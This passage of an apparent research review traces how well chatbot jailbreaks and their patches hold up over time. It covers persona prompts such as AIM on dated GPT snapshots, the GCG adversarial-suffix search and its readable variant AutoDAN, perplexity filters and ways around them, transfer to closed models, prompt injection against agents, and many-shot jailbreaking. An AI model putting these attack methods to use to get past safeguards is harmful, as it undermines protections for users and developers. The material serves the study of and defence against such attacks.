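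Takemoto's 51.3% and Shen and colleagues' 10.3% are both success rates for old prompts on the same snapshot. Much of the gap comes from counting, because Takemoto counted a success if any of 24 prompts worked on a question, while Shen and colleagues averaged the results of single prompts. Counting doesn't explain the March figures, though. If single prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, at least one of 24 should have worked on nearly every question, but Takemoto found only 77.2%. The studies used different selections of prompts and different language models as judges, and Takemoto's judge may have been stricter. The decline within each study is more reliable than any comparison between them.

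Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, tested a range of attacks on OpenAI's models every two weeks. They used the general names for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI can point to a newer version at any time, rather than dated snapshots. On February 16, 2024, OpenAI switched the name for GPT-3.5 from the June 2023 version to one from January 2024. Every attack except one then became less successful. Success rates fell most for popular jailbreaks from the internet and for most of the attacks that disguise a request, for example by encoding it.

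PAIR, in which one language model attacks another and rewrites its prompt after each failed attempt, was the exception. Two other automated attacks, GPTFuzz and TAP, also remained fairly stable. This study therefore found the same contrast as Takemoto's, using several attacks that other researchers had designed.

The model name GPT-4 still pointed to the June 2023 version, and the success rates of attacks on it barely changed, apart from small declines for two of them. A change in the researchers' methods therefore probably did not cause the drop on GPT-3.5.

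A patch can also be slow to reach users. For three months before February 16, software that used the general name for GPT-3.5 still got the June version, on which the old jailbreaks worked, even though the more resistant November snapshot already existed.

### One persona on two models

In the earliest snapshot test, Chen and colleagues used a single jailbreak, AIM, the persona prompt with the most votes on Jailbreak Chat. They combined it with 100 sensitive questions, ran the resulting prompts on the March and June 2023 versions of both models, and judged all the replies by hand.

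| Model | Plain questions, March | Plain questions, June | With AIM, March | With AIM, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% | 5% | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 8% | 100% | 96% |

GPT-3.5 barely changed, which matches what Shen and colleagues found for the same months. On GPT-4, AIM's success rate fell by more than half. This may reflect a patch against AIM, and the researchers described the newer GPT-4 as more robust to jailbreaks.

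That reading is doubtful because GPT-4 also answered far fewer of the plain questions in June, and the proportional drop was even larger than for AIM. If GPT-4 had become more likely to refuse in general, that could explain both drops, even if OpenAI had done nothing about personas.

GPT-4 had also become worse at following some instructions unrelated to safety. It put 99.5% of its answers in the requested format in March, but only 0.5% in June. A persona prompt is a long list of instructions about how to behave, so a model that follows instructions less closely may also be less likely to adopt the persona. In terms of Wei and colleagues' competing objectives, the model's tendency to follow instructions would have weakened, with no improvement in its ability to recognize a jailbreak.

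### Changes without a known cause

A snapshot test can show that a prompt stopped working between two dates, but additional tests are needed to explain why. The November snapshot of GPT-3.5 gave steady results on plain questions and refused to add 1 and 1, which both point to a defence specifically against jailbreaks. There is no comparable evidence for GPT-4 in June 2023 or GPT-3.5 in February 2024. Seven months of development separated the June 2023 and January 2024 versions, and any change made in that time could have affected the attacks.

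A model tested under a general name can also change without notice. Chu and colleagues saw small fluctuations in GPT-3.5 even after the February update and suspected that OpenAI was still adjusting it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that newer ChatGPT models behaved very differently in early October than in mid-August under the same name and through the same interface. It also found dramatically different results between the API and the chat website for what OpenAI presented as the same model. A jailbreak test on the API may therefore be a poor guide to what website users experience.

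Small changes may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues ran an opinion survey twice on each version of GPT-3.5, and 2.8% of the answers differed between runs for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. AIM's decline from 100% to 96% on GPT-3.5 is within that range, but its decline on GPT-4 is far outside it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviewed the Chen study and later studies of changing models and found that none stated the smallest change it could detect.

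Individual replies to the same jailbreak vary even more. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) sampled ten replies to each prompt, and the scores for nearly one in five prompts ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. Averaging over thousands of replies, as Shen and colleagues did, reduces the effect of this variation.

### Answers that count as successes but help nobody

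In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) suspected that researchers were exaggerating the success of jailbreaks by counting useless answers as successes. One earlier study had reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 for questions translated into languages such as Scots Gaelic, and quoted the start of a reply that appeared to explain how to make a bomb. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attempt and read the full replies, they found no usable information about explosives.

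Five people rated 1,361 replies from 0 to 1 for how far each gave the attacker what they wanted, and their ratings were used to test automated judges. The simplest judge, which looks for stock phrases of refusal, scored replies 0.48 too high on average. It also tended to rank jailbreaks higher when people ranked them lower.

Their own judge, StrongREJECT, gives a refusal 0. Any other reply gets the average of two ratings, for how specific and how convincing it is:

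score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The scores were 0.01 too high on average. Nguyen and colleagues later gave the same scoring instructions to the stricter of their judges.

Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable, which helps explain the empty answers. They added jailbreaks to harmful questions for Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, and to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. Neither model would have refused these questions without a jailbreak, so any loss of quality had to come from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to produce the worst answers.

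This matters less when comparing snapshots, because a judge that is equally lenient in March and November overstates both success rates but still detects a decline. The comparison would be misleading only if the share of useless answers changed between snapshots, which might happen if a newer model followed complicated prompts better.

Shen and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful only if the reply answered the question, a stricter test than the absence of a refusal. Their judge agreed with people on 90% of 400 replies, but the error rates they report imply that it wrongly passed roughly one failed reply in seven. That would be enough to produce the entire 10.3% success rate in November. The true error was likely smaller, since plain refusals are probably easier to judge than the average failure, but the old prompts may have been even less effective than the figure suggests.

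Their questions, which GPT-4 wrote, were a weaker point. Souly and colleagues noted that some were impossible to answer, such as one asking whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" without naming any. Others were barely forbidden, which is why GPT-3.5 answered 41% of them with no jailbreak.

Differences like these can double a jailbreak's measured success rate. Chen and colleagues found that AIM succeeded on 31% of questions to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Chu and colleagues got 62% with a prompt of the same name while "GPT-4" pointed to the same version. They used different questions, and GPT-4 answered 38% of them without a jailbreak, compared with 5% of Chen and colleagues' questions. Other studies also define success differently. *JailMeter* lists seven whose definitions range from the absence of refusal phrases to a violation of OpenAI's or Meta's policies. Someone who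 compared a 2023 figure from one study with a 2024 figure from another could easily conclude that a jailbreak had been patched when it had not.

### Famous prompts

The choice of jailbreaks also biases the results. Chen and colleagues used the most popular prompt on Jailbreak Chat, and Chu and colleagues used the top three. The site ranked prompts by votes, according to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), so OpenAI's staff could find the same prompts just as easily. Tests of famous jailbreaks are therefore likely to make patches look broader than they are.

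Shen and colleagues' results indicate roughly how large this bias is. In November, the obscure prompts succeeded 16.2% of the time and the well-known ones 10.3%, a fairly small difference. The gap was wider for the best prompts in each group, at 86.7% and 47.7%. Even the obscure prompts were ones that researchers had found. None of these tests included jailbreaks that people kept to themselves, as the Discord users tried to do with Anarchy.

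### Later comparisons

More recent studies have repeated old attacks on newer models, but they mostly compare different models rather than dated versions of one model. *JailMeter* comes closest to testing dated versions, and it reported lower success rates on newer Llama and GPT models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, ran known attacks on GPT-3.5 and on later models from several companies. One adaptive attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5, 5% on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and never on OpenAI's o1-mini. It succeeded 99% of the time on DeepSeek-V3 and 95% on the largest Qwen3 model tested, both also much newer than GPT-3.5.

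*PandaGuard* (2025) found that some Qwen3 models resisted jailbreaks less well than older Qwen2.5 models in the same family, and that newer models varied more in their resistance than older ones. Its explanation was that a model does not become more resistant just by being larger or newer, and that developers have to work on resistance deliberately for each model.

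## Computed suffixes from July 2023: blocked strings and new strings

People wrote most of the jailbreaks in the snapshot tests by hand. In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described a way to generate them by computer. The method uses a search program to find a suffix, a short string of mostly meaningless text that is added to the end of an unchanged forbidden request. One suffix could get a chatbot to answer many different forbidden requests, and some suffixes worked on commercial chatbots whose inner workings the researchers could not see.

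New DAN prompts had appeared only as fast as people could write them, and OpenAI's staff could read them on Reddit. A search program can produce new strings as long as somebody pays for computing time, and whoever runs it doesn't have to post them. A patch against computed suffixes is therefore of little use unless it also works on strings the developer has never seen.

### What the search looks for

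The attack relies on the same weakness as the prompts Wei and colleagues tested, which told the model to begin its reply with agreement. Zou and colleagues instead searched for the text that made such an opening most likely.

Call the request r and the suffix s. The target is an opening that agrees and repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is how to" followed by the task. It consists of the tokens t₁ to t_H. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so the researchers could calculate how likely the model was to produce the whole opening. The search tries to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

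L(s) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | r, s) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | r, s, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The loss is zero when the model is certain to open with the target and rises as that opening becomes less likely. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, the loss is 6.9. A suffix that raises the probability to 1 in 2 lowers the loss to 0.7.

The formula doesn't include the harmful answer, and the attacker doesn't need to know it, because the model writes it after the opening. The target repeats the request so that the model answers it. Otherwise, a suffix could make "Sure" a likely first word just by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke.

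### How gradients guide the search

The suffixes were 20 tokens long. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ such strings, far too many to try. The researchers narrowed the choice by using open models, whose weights (internal numbers) anyone can download. A program can use the weights to calculate a gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if a different token stood at a given position.

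The estimate is rough because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and a token can only be replaced whole. The program therefore uses gradients only to shortlist promising replacements. It runs the model on a sample of them, measures the actual loss for each, keeps the one with the lowest loss and repeats the process. The researchers started with a row of exclamation marks and ran 500 cycles. They called the method greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. When they computed a separate string for each of 100 harmful requests, the method succeeded on 99% of the requests with the open model Vicuna and 56% with Llama 2.

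### Why one string can serve many requests and models

A model can open its reply to any request in almost the same way, so a string that makes it agree to one request may make it agree to others. To find such a string, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for 25 requests and searched for a single string that lowered the total. The program started with one request and added another each time the string worked on all the earlier ones. The finished string succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 84% on Llama 2 when tested on 100 requests not used in the search.

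Strings made for a single request often work on others. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif computed 1,200 such strings on a small version of Google's open model Gemma 2 and tried them on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The subject of the original request may matter little. In tests on open models, *AnchorRep* (2026) found that strings made for cybercrime requests worked on 48% of other cybercrime requests but on every misinformation request.

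To make a string work on several models, the researchers added up the losses across models as well. They used two sizes of Vicuna and, for one string, two sizes of another open model, Guanaco. They then pasted the finished strings into closed chatbots without further adjustment.

Nobody knows exactly why these attacks transfer between models. One possible reason is that Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so a string that worked on Vicuna was likely to work on ChatGPT. Kolter (2023), one of the researchers behind the attack, said in a talk that December, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, that this could not explain the success on other chatbots. He thought the most likely cause was that all these models learn from similar text. They may pick up the same patterns, which help them predict text but mean nothing to people, and a computed suffix may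 use those patterns. Research on image models gives this idea some support. According to *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), earlier work found that different image models tend to learn similar fragile features, which leaves them open to the same attacks.

### Success rates on commercial chatbots

Zou and colleagues tested the strings with 388 harmful requests on March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Google's PaLM 2.

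| What the researchers sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The request and an instruction to begin with agreement | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The better of two strings made on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| One string made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
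| Three strings joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of the four strings above works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In the last row, each request had up to four chances to succeed. For PaLM 2, the researchers checked eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied, so its 66.0% reflects up to 32 tries per request.

The paper's text gives other figures, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and some of the press repeated them. Popular Science's *Researchers found a command that could ‘jailbreak’ chatbots like Bard and GPT* reported that a suffix that worked on both versions of Vicuna would work 87.9% of the time on GPT-3.5. The table gives 34.3% for a single string of that kind.

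The original study's method of judging replies also raised the success rates somewhat. According to *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the study counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues labelled 600 replies by hand and found that this method overestimated success by 15% on GPT-3.5 and 9% on GPT-4. Even after a correction of that size, the suffixes did far better than the plain requests on every model except Claude 2, where their 2.1% success rate amounts to about eight requests.

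One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, which brought the strings' success rate close to 100%. A suffix that failed on Claude 2 could succeed after a short word game that replaced the key terms of the request.

### The companies block the published strings

Cade Metz (2023) of The New York Times (not the Metz who had tried prompts from Jailbreak Chat) reported that the researchers told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their methods a few days before publishing the paper on July 27. The researchers included some of the strings in the paper and withheld others. All three companies said they were working on their safeguards, but none described a patch.

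Willison reported in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that he tried a published string on ChatGPT on the day of publication and it worked as described. He used his own software tool, not the ChatGPT website, so he might have missed a block that OpenAI had applied only to the website. A week after publication, Popular Science wrote that many of the specific examples had stopped working.

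In August 2023, Will Knight reported in WIRED that the companies had blocked the published strings, and that Kolter then sent the magazine new ones that worked on both ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Kolter told WIRED, "We have thousands of these."

In his December talk, Kolter said that, as far as he knew, the companies' patch was only a rule matching the exact string printed in the press, probably added because so many people were pasting it in. He had opened the talk by asking ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, for a tutorial on hot-wiring a car, and it refused. When he added a different string, it complied on the first try. He said the string worked about half the time and that GPT-4 was harder to break.

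A rule of this kind works only at the first of the four levels of change, where the attacker sends the same text again. It was narrower than the November 2023 change to GPT-3.5, which also stopped many reworded role-plays. Blocking one string may still have been reasonable, because it took almost no effort, blocked hardly any harmless requests and stopped the many people who had copied the string from a news article. Kolter did not consider a chatbot's car-theft tutorial a serious danger. He worried more about programs that let a language model read untrusted text and act on it.

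Kolter also described two broader changes. In about October 2023, his team's attacks stopped working on ChatGPT altogether. The chatbot would start to answer, then break off and decline. Kolter thought that OpenAI had added a model to check the output and later removed it because it interfered with ordinary use, though he could not confirm this. If he was right, OpenAI briefly had a patch that worked against new strings.

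Kolter believed that Anthropic had also applied whatever protected Claude 2 to Claude 1, which became much more resistant than it had been in the summer. His team could still break Claude 1 with some manual work.

### The claim that such attacks may never be fully patched

Zou and colleagues wrote on a web page published with the paper that it was unclear whether companies could ever fully patch this behaviour, and that the nature of deep learning might make such attacks inevitable. Schneier (2023) put it more strongly in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, writing that OpenAI could patch the example but that "there are infinitely more where that came from."

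The argument rests largely on research into image recognition. For about ten years, researchers had known how to change an image slightly so that a program misidentified it, and they had found no defence that companies were willing to use. The best method, adversarial training, took a lot of computation, made the programs less accurate and protected against only a few kinds of attack. Detectors for altered images had also failed, because an attacker could search for an image that fooled both the detector and the program.

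In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a language model that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. According to Kolter, his team computed a string that same day that made Llama Guard label a question about bomb-making as safe. The team had Llama Guard's weights, but an attacker would not have the weights of a filter that a company kept private.

Attacks on language models are also much harder to compute than attacks on image models, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a token whole. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) estimated that finding a suffix took 100,000 to 1 million times as much computation as finding an attack on an image model.

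Effective strings may also be less varied than their number suggests. Kolter noticed that his team's random-looking search sometimes arrived at phrases that people had already discovered by hand, which gave him hope that developers could limit the range of text that works. If effective strings share a few features, a patch might cover those features without listing the strings.

### Filters for improbable text

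One shared feature was obvious, since most suffixes looked like gibberish. Jain and colleagues tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens x₁ to xₙ:

log perplexity = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A perplexity of 12 means the model's prediction of each token was, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. Zhu and colleagues measured a median perplexity of 126 for ordinary user prompts and an average of about 288,000 for GCG suffixes made on Vicuna.

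Jain and colleagues set their filter's threshold to let through every harmful test request without a suffix, so any harmful prompt it caught was caught because of the suffix. Across five open models, the filter missed at most 1% of the prompts with suffixes. Another version missed none by checking the text in short stretches, so that normal words could not hide a strange passage.

The filter needed no list of known strings. It reached the third level of the four-level scale, where the attacker uses the same technique with a new text. However, it flagged 6% of harmless prompts, and the version that checked short stretches flagged 9%. Jain and colleagues considered this too many to block outright. They suggested sending flagged prompts to another safeguard, such as a program that breaks up the string by paraphrasing the prompt.

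Jain and colleagues also tried to get past their own filter by adding perplexity to the loss, so that the search would favor strings that were both effective and probable. The program mostly failed to find any. As it gave more weight to probable text, the success rate fell below that of harmful requests with no suffix. Shorter strings did better, and some passed the stricter filter, but they also lost much of their effect. In image recognition, by contrast, an attacker can usually satisfy both goals. The researchers left open whether text was a safer domain or the search programs of 2023 were too weak.

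### Readable suffixes

Zhu and colleagues responded within about two months with AutoDAN, a search program that writes a suffix one token at a time from left to right, as a language model does. At each step it picks a token that reads naturally and makes the target opening more likely. GCG instead changes tokens anywhere in a fixed-length string, and changing an early word can ruin the sense of everything after it.

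The researchers set a perplexity filter to flag 10% of ordinary user prompts. They tested three kinds of string on Vicuna with requests that the search had not used.

| Search method | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 96.4% | 0% |
| GCG with perplexity added to the loss | 86.9% | 21.1% |
| AutoDAN | 88.0% | 88.0% |

AutoDAN's suffixes had an average perplexity of 12, so they were more predictable than most of what people type. To cut their success rate to below 60%, the filter would have had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts.

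The readable suffixes also transferred better to closed models. Those made on Vicuna succeeded 66.1% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 29.4% on GPT-4, compared with 16.7% and 0% for GCG strings also made on Vicuna alone. These rates were measured on Microsoft's Azure service before its filter checked the replies, but the filter stopped few of the AutoDAN successes.

Many of the computed suffixes resembled jailbreaks that people had written, although nobody had given the program examples. Some moved the request into a fictional city, a foreign language or a piece of computer code, while others added detailed instructions about format. Zhu and colleagues connected the changes of setting to mismatched generalization and the detailed instructions to competing objectives, the two causes of failure that Wei and colleagues had proposed.

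The perplexity filter thus stopped almost all new GCG strings but almost no AutoDAN strings. It detected gibberish, a side effect of GCG that an attacker could avoid. AutoDAN pursues nearly the same objective as GCG, so it is debatable whether it is a new technique or the old one with a new text. Either way, a developer who tested the filter only on GCG strings would have greatly overestimated its patch transfer.

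### How suffixes take over the model's attention

A patch might transfer further if it acted on what a suffix does inside the model. Ben-Tov and colleagues studied this in 2025 by examining attention, the process by which a model draws information from earlier tokens as it handles each new one. Chat software places a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the reply to mark where the model's turn begins. The researchers found that GCG suffixes work mainly by controlling what information reaches those tokens.

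When the researchers blocked the flow of information from the suffix to the fixed tokens in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, nearly all of them failed. Blocking other routes, such as the one from the suffix to the opening words of the reply, made much less difference. Blocking the flow to the fixed tokens still defeated most of the attacks when the researchers forced the model to begin its reply with agreement, so the suffix must do more than produce the word "Sure". In the reverse experiment, they copied the attention results at the fixed tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

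To measure the takeover, the researchers calculated each part of the prompt's share of the attention result at the last token before the reply. GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak that demanded agreement. In some layers, the suffix accounted for nearly all of the result, and the harmful request had almost no influence. The strings with the strongest takeover also tended to work on the most requests, which makes sense because a string that leaves the request with little influence should work whatever the request is.

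When the researchers weakened this effect inside the model, the success rate fell by at least half and the model's ordinary performance hardly suffered. A developer could make this change without knowing any particular string. But the discovery can also help attackers, because Ben-Tov and colleagues searched for strings with a strong takeover and made suffixes that were up to five times as universal in some cases.

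The experiments used small open models and GCG strings. Handwritten jailbreaks took over the models' attention much less than GCG strings did, so a patch aimed at this mechanism would probably do little against role-play. It might also do little against AutoDAN's readable suffixes, which the study did not test.

### The decline of attack transfer

The strings transferred to other models less widely than the first results suggested. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (April 2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy computed new strings on Vicuna and Guanaco and tried them on 13 open models. On three of the models, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, the average increase in success rate over the plain request was zero. Strings made on one size of Llama 2 did not work on the other size.

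Developers had trained all the resistant models for safety with comparisons between better and worse answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Most of the vulnerable models had received only supervised fine-tuning, often on another chatbot's replies. These models refused most plain requests, so they could look safe, but a suffix could still make them comply. The training method may not be the whole cause, since companies such as Meta and Google probably also put more work into safety than the small teams behind Vicuna and Guanaco.

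If the training method does matter, then general safety training helped against a technique the developers had probably not trained on, which would be a case of broad patch transfer. However, the studies' results are hard to reconcile. Strings that Meade and colleagues computed directly on the larger Llama 2 raised the attack success rate by only 4 percentage points on average, whereas Zou and colleagues had reported a success rate of 84% on the smaller one. Meade and colleagues used a stricter judge and more varied requests, and they found that the search results varied widely between runs.

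On closed models, they reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They drew no firm conclusion from this, because OpenAI might have patched the models against such strings without announcing it, and its filters and system prompts were unknown.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) still called transfer a major vulnerability. It argued that no method could compute universal jailbreaks for large closed models by querying them alone, so attackers would compute them on open models and then use them on closed ones. A later measurement suggests that this had become difficult. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (June 2026) used GCG to compute strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and tried them on other models.

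| Model | Strings made for one task | Strings made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, on which the strings were made | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The strings kept much of their effect within the Qwen family but lost nearly all of it on other models. The researchers tested only tasks where the strings had already worked on Qwen3-4B, which favoured the attack.

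The 2023 study tested chat requests, while this one tested instructions planted in data that an AI agent would read while doing a job for its user, such as an email or a file. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the planted instruction, for example by sending a message. That required the agent to use its tools correctly, which is harder than writing a compliant reply. The right response was to ignore an instruction from the wrong source rather than to refuse a harmful request. The drop from GPT-4's 46.9% in 2023 to less than 2% for GPT-5 therefore reflects changes in both the models and the test.

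### Did the technique stop working, or only the cheap version?

These results suggest that by 2026, someone who computed a string on a small open model and pasted it into a leading closed one would usually fail. It is less clear whether patches against suffixes were the reason. GCG had become a standard tool for testing models, so developers could easily have trained on its output or filtered it. But general safety training and the growing difference between closed models and small open ones may also have contributed. If strings transferred to GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's output, they would transfer poorly to a model that no open model had been trained to imitate, even without a patch. Separating these causes would require trying the same strings on dated snapshots of one closed model, as Shen and colleagues did with role-play prompts.

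Attackers did better when they could test their attempts on the target. Hofer and colleagues also used TAP, an automated attack in which a language model writes prompts and revises them based on the target's replies. It succeeded in about 5% of attempts on GPT-5, compared with less than 1% for strings carried over from open models. When the researchers ran TAP four times, its more general form succeeded at least once on 30% of the tasks. These successes show that a low transfer rate is a poor measure of a model's safety. They do not show that gibberish suffixes still work on GPT-5, because TAP writes ordinary sentences.

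Defences that seem to stop suffixes can also fail against a better search. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) raised the success rate of attacks on models trained to ignore planted instructions from near zero to as much as 96%. They did this by starting the search on partly trained versions of the models, which a real attacker would not normally have.

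The evidence therefore best fits the narrower conclusion that the 2023 method, in which attackers searched for a string on their own computers and sent the chatbot only the finished one, mostly stopped working on leading closed models. Open models remain exposed because anyone can download the weights and search on the model itself. For closed models, the change is still a practical gain, because an attacker who has to search on the chatbot itself must send it many failed attempts, and the company can record those attempts and ban the account.

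## Many-shot jailbreaking from April 2024

On April 2, 2024, Anthropic published a jailbreak that needs only a very long prompt, not the search program and open-model weights needed to compute a suffix. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which a user asks forbidden questions and an AI assistant answers every one, then puts the real request at the end. The model tends to continue the pattern and answer that request too. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) called each invented exchange a "shot".

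Short versions of the attack already existed. According to *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), ten examples raised the success rate on Vicuna from 1% to 87% in an earlier study. Better-defended models resisted a handful of examples. When Anil and colleagues tested harmful requests on Claude 2.0, five examples never worked, but 256 worked consistently.

Prompts with hundreds of examples had only recently become possible, as models' context windows (the most text they can process at once) grew. In early 2023, a context window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's research summary, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). By April 2024, some models could process 1,000,000 tokens or more. The researchers' longest prompts had about 70,000 tokens, and the jailbreak's success rate was still rising at that length.

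The attack worked on models from several companies. After about 128 examples, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B all gave psychopathic answers to nearly every question on a yes-or-no personality test. Claude 2.0 also insulted users who asked harmless questions, more than half the time after about eight examples and more than 90% of the time after 256.

Some members of the team repeated the work with separate code and a public set of 200 harmful requests. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests against Claude 2.0. PAIR, the best of the other attacks tested on that model, had succeeded on 2%.

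An attacker needed the API to use the standard version of the attack, because ChatGPT and Claude's website did not let users insert invented replies into the conversation history.

### An ability developers want to keep

Anil and colleagues traced the attack to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without changing its weights. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations, the model will translate the next word without being told to. Longer context windows make this ability more useful. Google DeepMind's *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), published two weeks after the jailbreak, reported significant gains on many kinds of task when prompts contained hundreds or thousands of examples instead of a few.

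Anil and colleagues found evidence for the link by giving Claude 2.0's base model growing numbers of examples from six ordinary tests, including logic and trivia questions. Its performance improved along the same kind of curve as the jailbreak's effectiveness. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also learned faster from examples and needed fewer of them before they gave harmful answers.

If the same mechanism lets a model learn both harmful behaviour and useful tasks from a prompt, a patch that stops it from learning harmful behaviour may also make it worse at learning useful tasks. But similar curves are only indirect evidence of a shared mechanism, and a developer could still train a model to treat harmful examples differently from harmless ones.

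### The power law

Counting successes is a poor way to study an attack that almost never works, because a rate of one in a million looks the same as zero. Anil and colleagues therefore measured the probability that the model gave to particular harmful answers. For a prompt with n examples, the average over many requests followed this formula:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

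The left side is a loss like the one in the suffix search, but it covers the whole harmful answer, not just its opening. A lower loss again means a stronger attack. When K is zero, the formula is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. C, which the researchers called the intercept, sets the height of the line at one example. The exponent α sets how steeply the loss falls as the attacker adds examples. The loss never drops below K, however long the prompt is.

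The researchers offered a simplified model of why a power law appears. In it, one part of the network averages information from all the examples. Every example shows the assistant complying, but each also has its own details. Averaging n varied examples shrinks the influence of those details in proportion to 1/√n, which gives an exponent of 1/2. If the examples are identical, there are no differing details to average out, and the exponent is 1. They left it to future work to test whether real models behave this way.

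### Why raising the intercept is not enough

If K is zero, the number of examples an attacker needs to bring the loss down to a level L is:

n = (C/L)^(1/α)

When a question has a one-word answer, as in the personality test, the loss translates directly into the chance of a harmful reply. This example uses invented values, C = 10 and α = 0.5, to keep the arithmetic simple. With 100 examples, the loss is 10/√100 = 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37%. The table compares patches that change C or α.

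| Patch | Chance with 1 example | Chance with 100 examples | Examples needed for 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 22,000 | 37% | 100 |
| C doubled to 20 | 1 in 485 million | 14% | 400 |
| α halved to 0.25 | 1 in 22,000 | 4% | 10,000 |
| α reduced to 0 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 22,000 | No number is enough |

A developer who tested only with short prompts would choose the wrong patch, doubling C instead of halving α. Doubling C makes the model look 22,000 times safer in a test with one example, but the attacker only has to write a prompt four times as long. Halving α doesn't change the result of that test, but it forces the attacker to use 100 times as many examples.

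Examples in the researchers' longest prompts averaged roughly 300 tokens each. At that length, 400 examples take up 120,000 tokens and fit in a 1,000,000-token window, but 10,000 examples take up 3,000,000 tokens and do not fit. Raising the intercept can therefore defend a model with a short window, but the defence weakens each time the developer lengthens the window.

An attacker can also lower the intercept again. When Anil and colleagues also told the model to begin its answer with agreement, a technique Wei and colleagues had studied, the attack became stronger at every length they tried. Adding a GCG suffix helped greatly when the prompt had no examples but much less when it had many.

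### What Anthropic tried

The researchers first checked whether ordinary safety training protected against the attack. They measured the power law at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training raised the intercept without lowering the exponent.

Anthropic's researchers then trained models on the attack itself. For supervised fine-tuning, they built prompts with up to ten examples, some harmful and some harmless, and always paired them with a harmless final answer. Tests with up to 30 examples again showed a higher intercept and a nearly unchanged exponent. Reinforcement learning on a small Claude model, also with up to ten examples per prompt, did no better, even when these attacks made up half of the training prompts. Anthropic wrote that this kind of training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

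Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked better. The researchers tested two ways of doing this on Claude 2.0, using requests for deceptive content and attacks with 205 examples.

| Change to the prompt | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| 20 examples of refusals placed in front | 54% |
| Warnings placed before and after | 2% |

The warnings told the model that the prompt might be an attempt to trick it and that it was free to refuse. They also worked against shorter attacks. Two short warnings countered 205 examples, although thousands of training prompts had not changed the exponent. This difference is surprising, but the two results are hard to compare because one is a success rate and the other is a slope.

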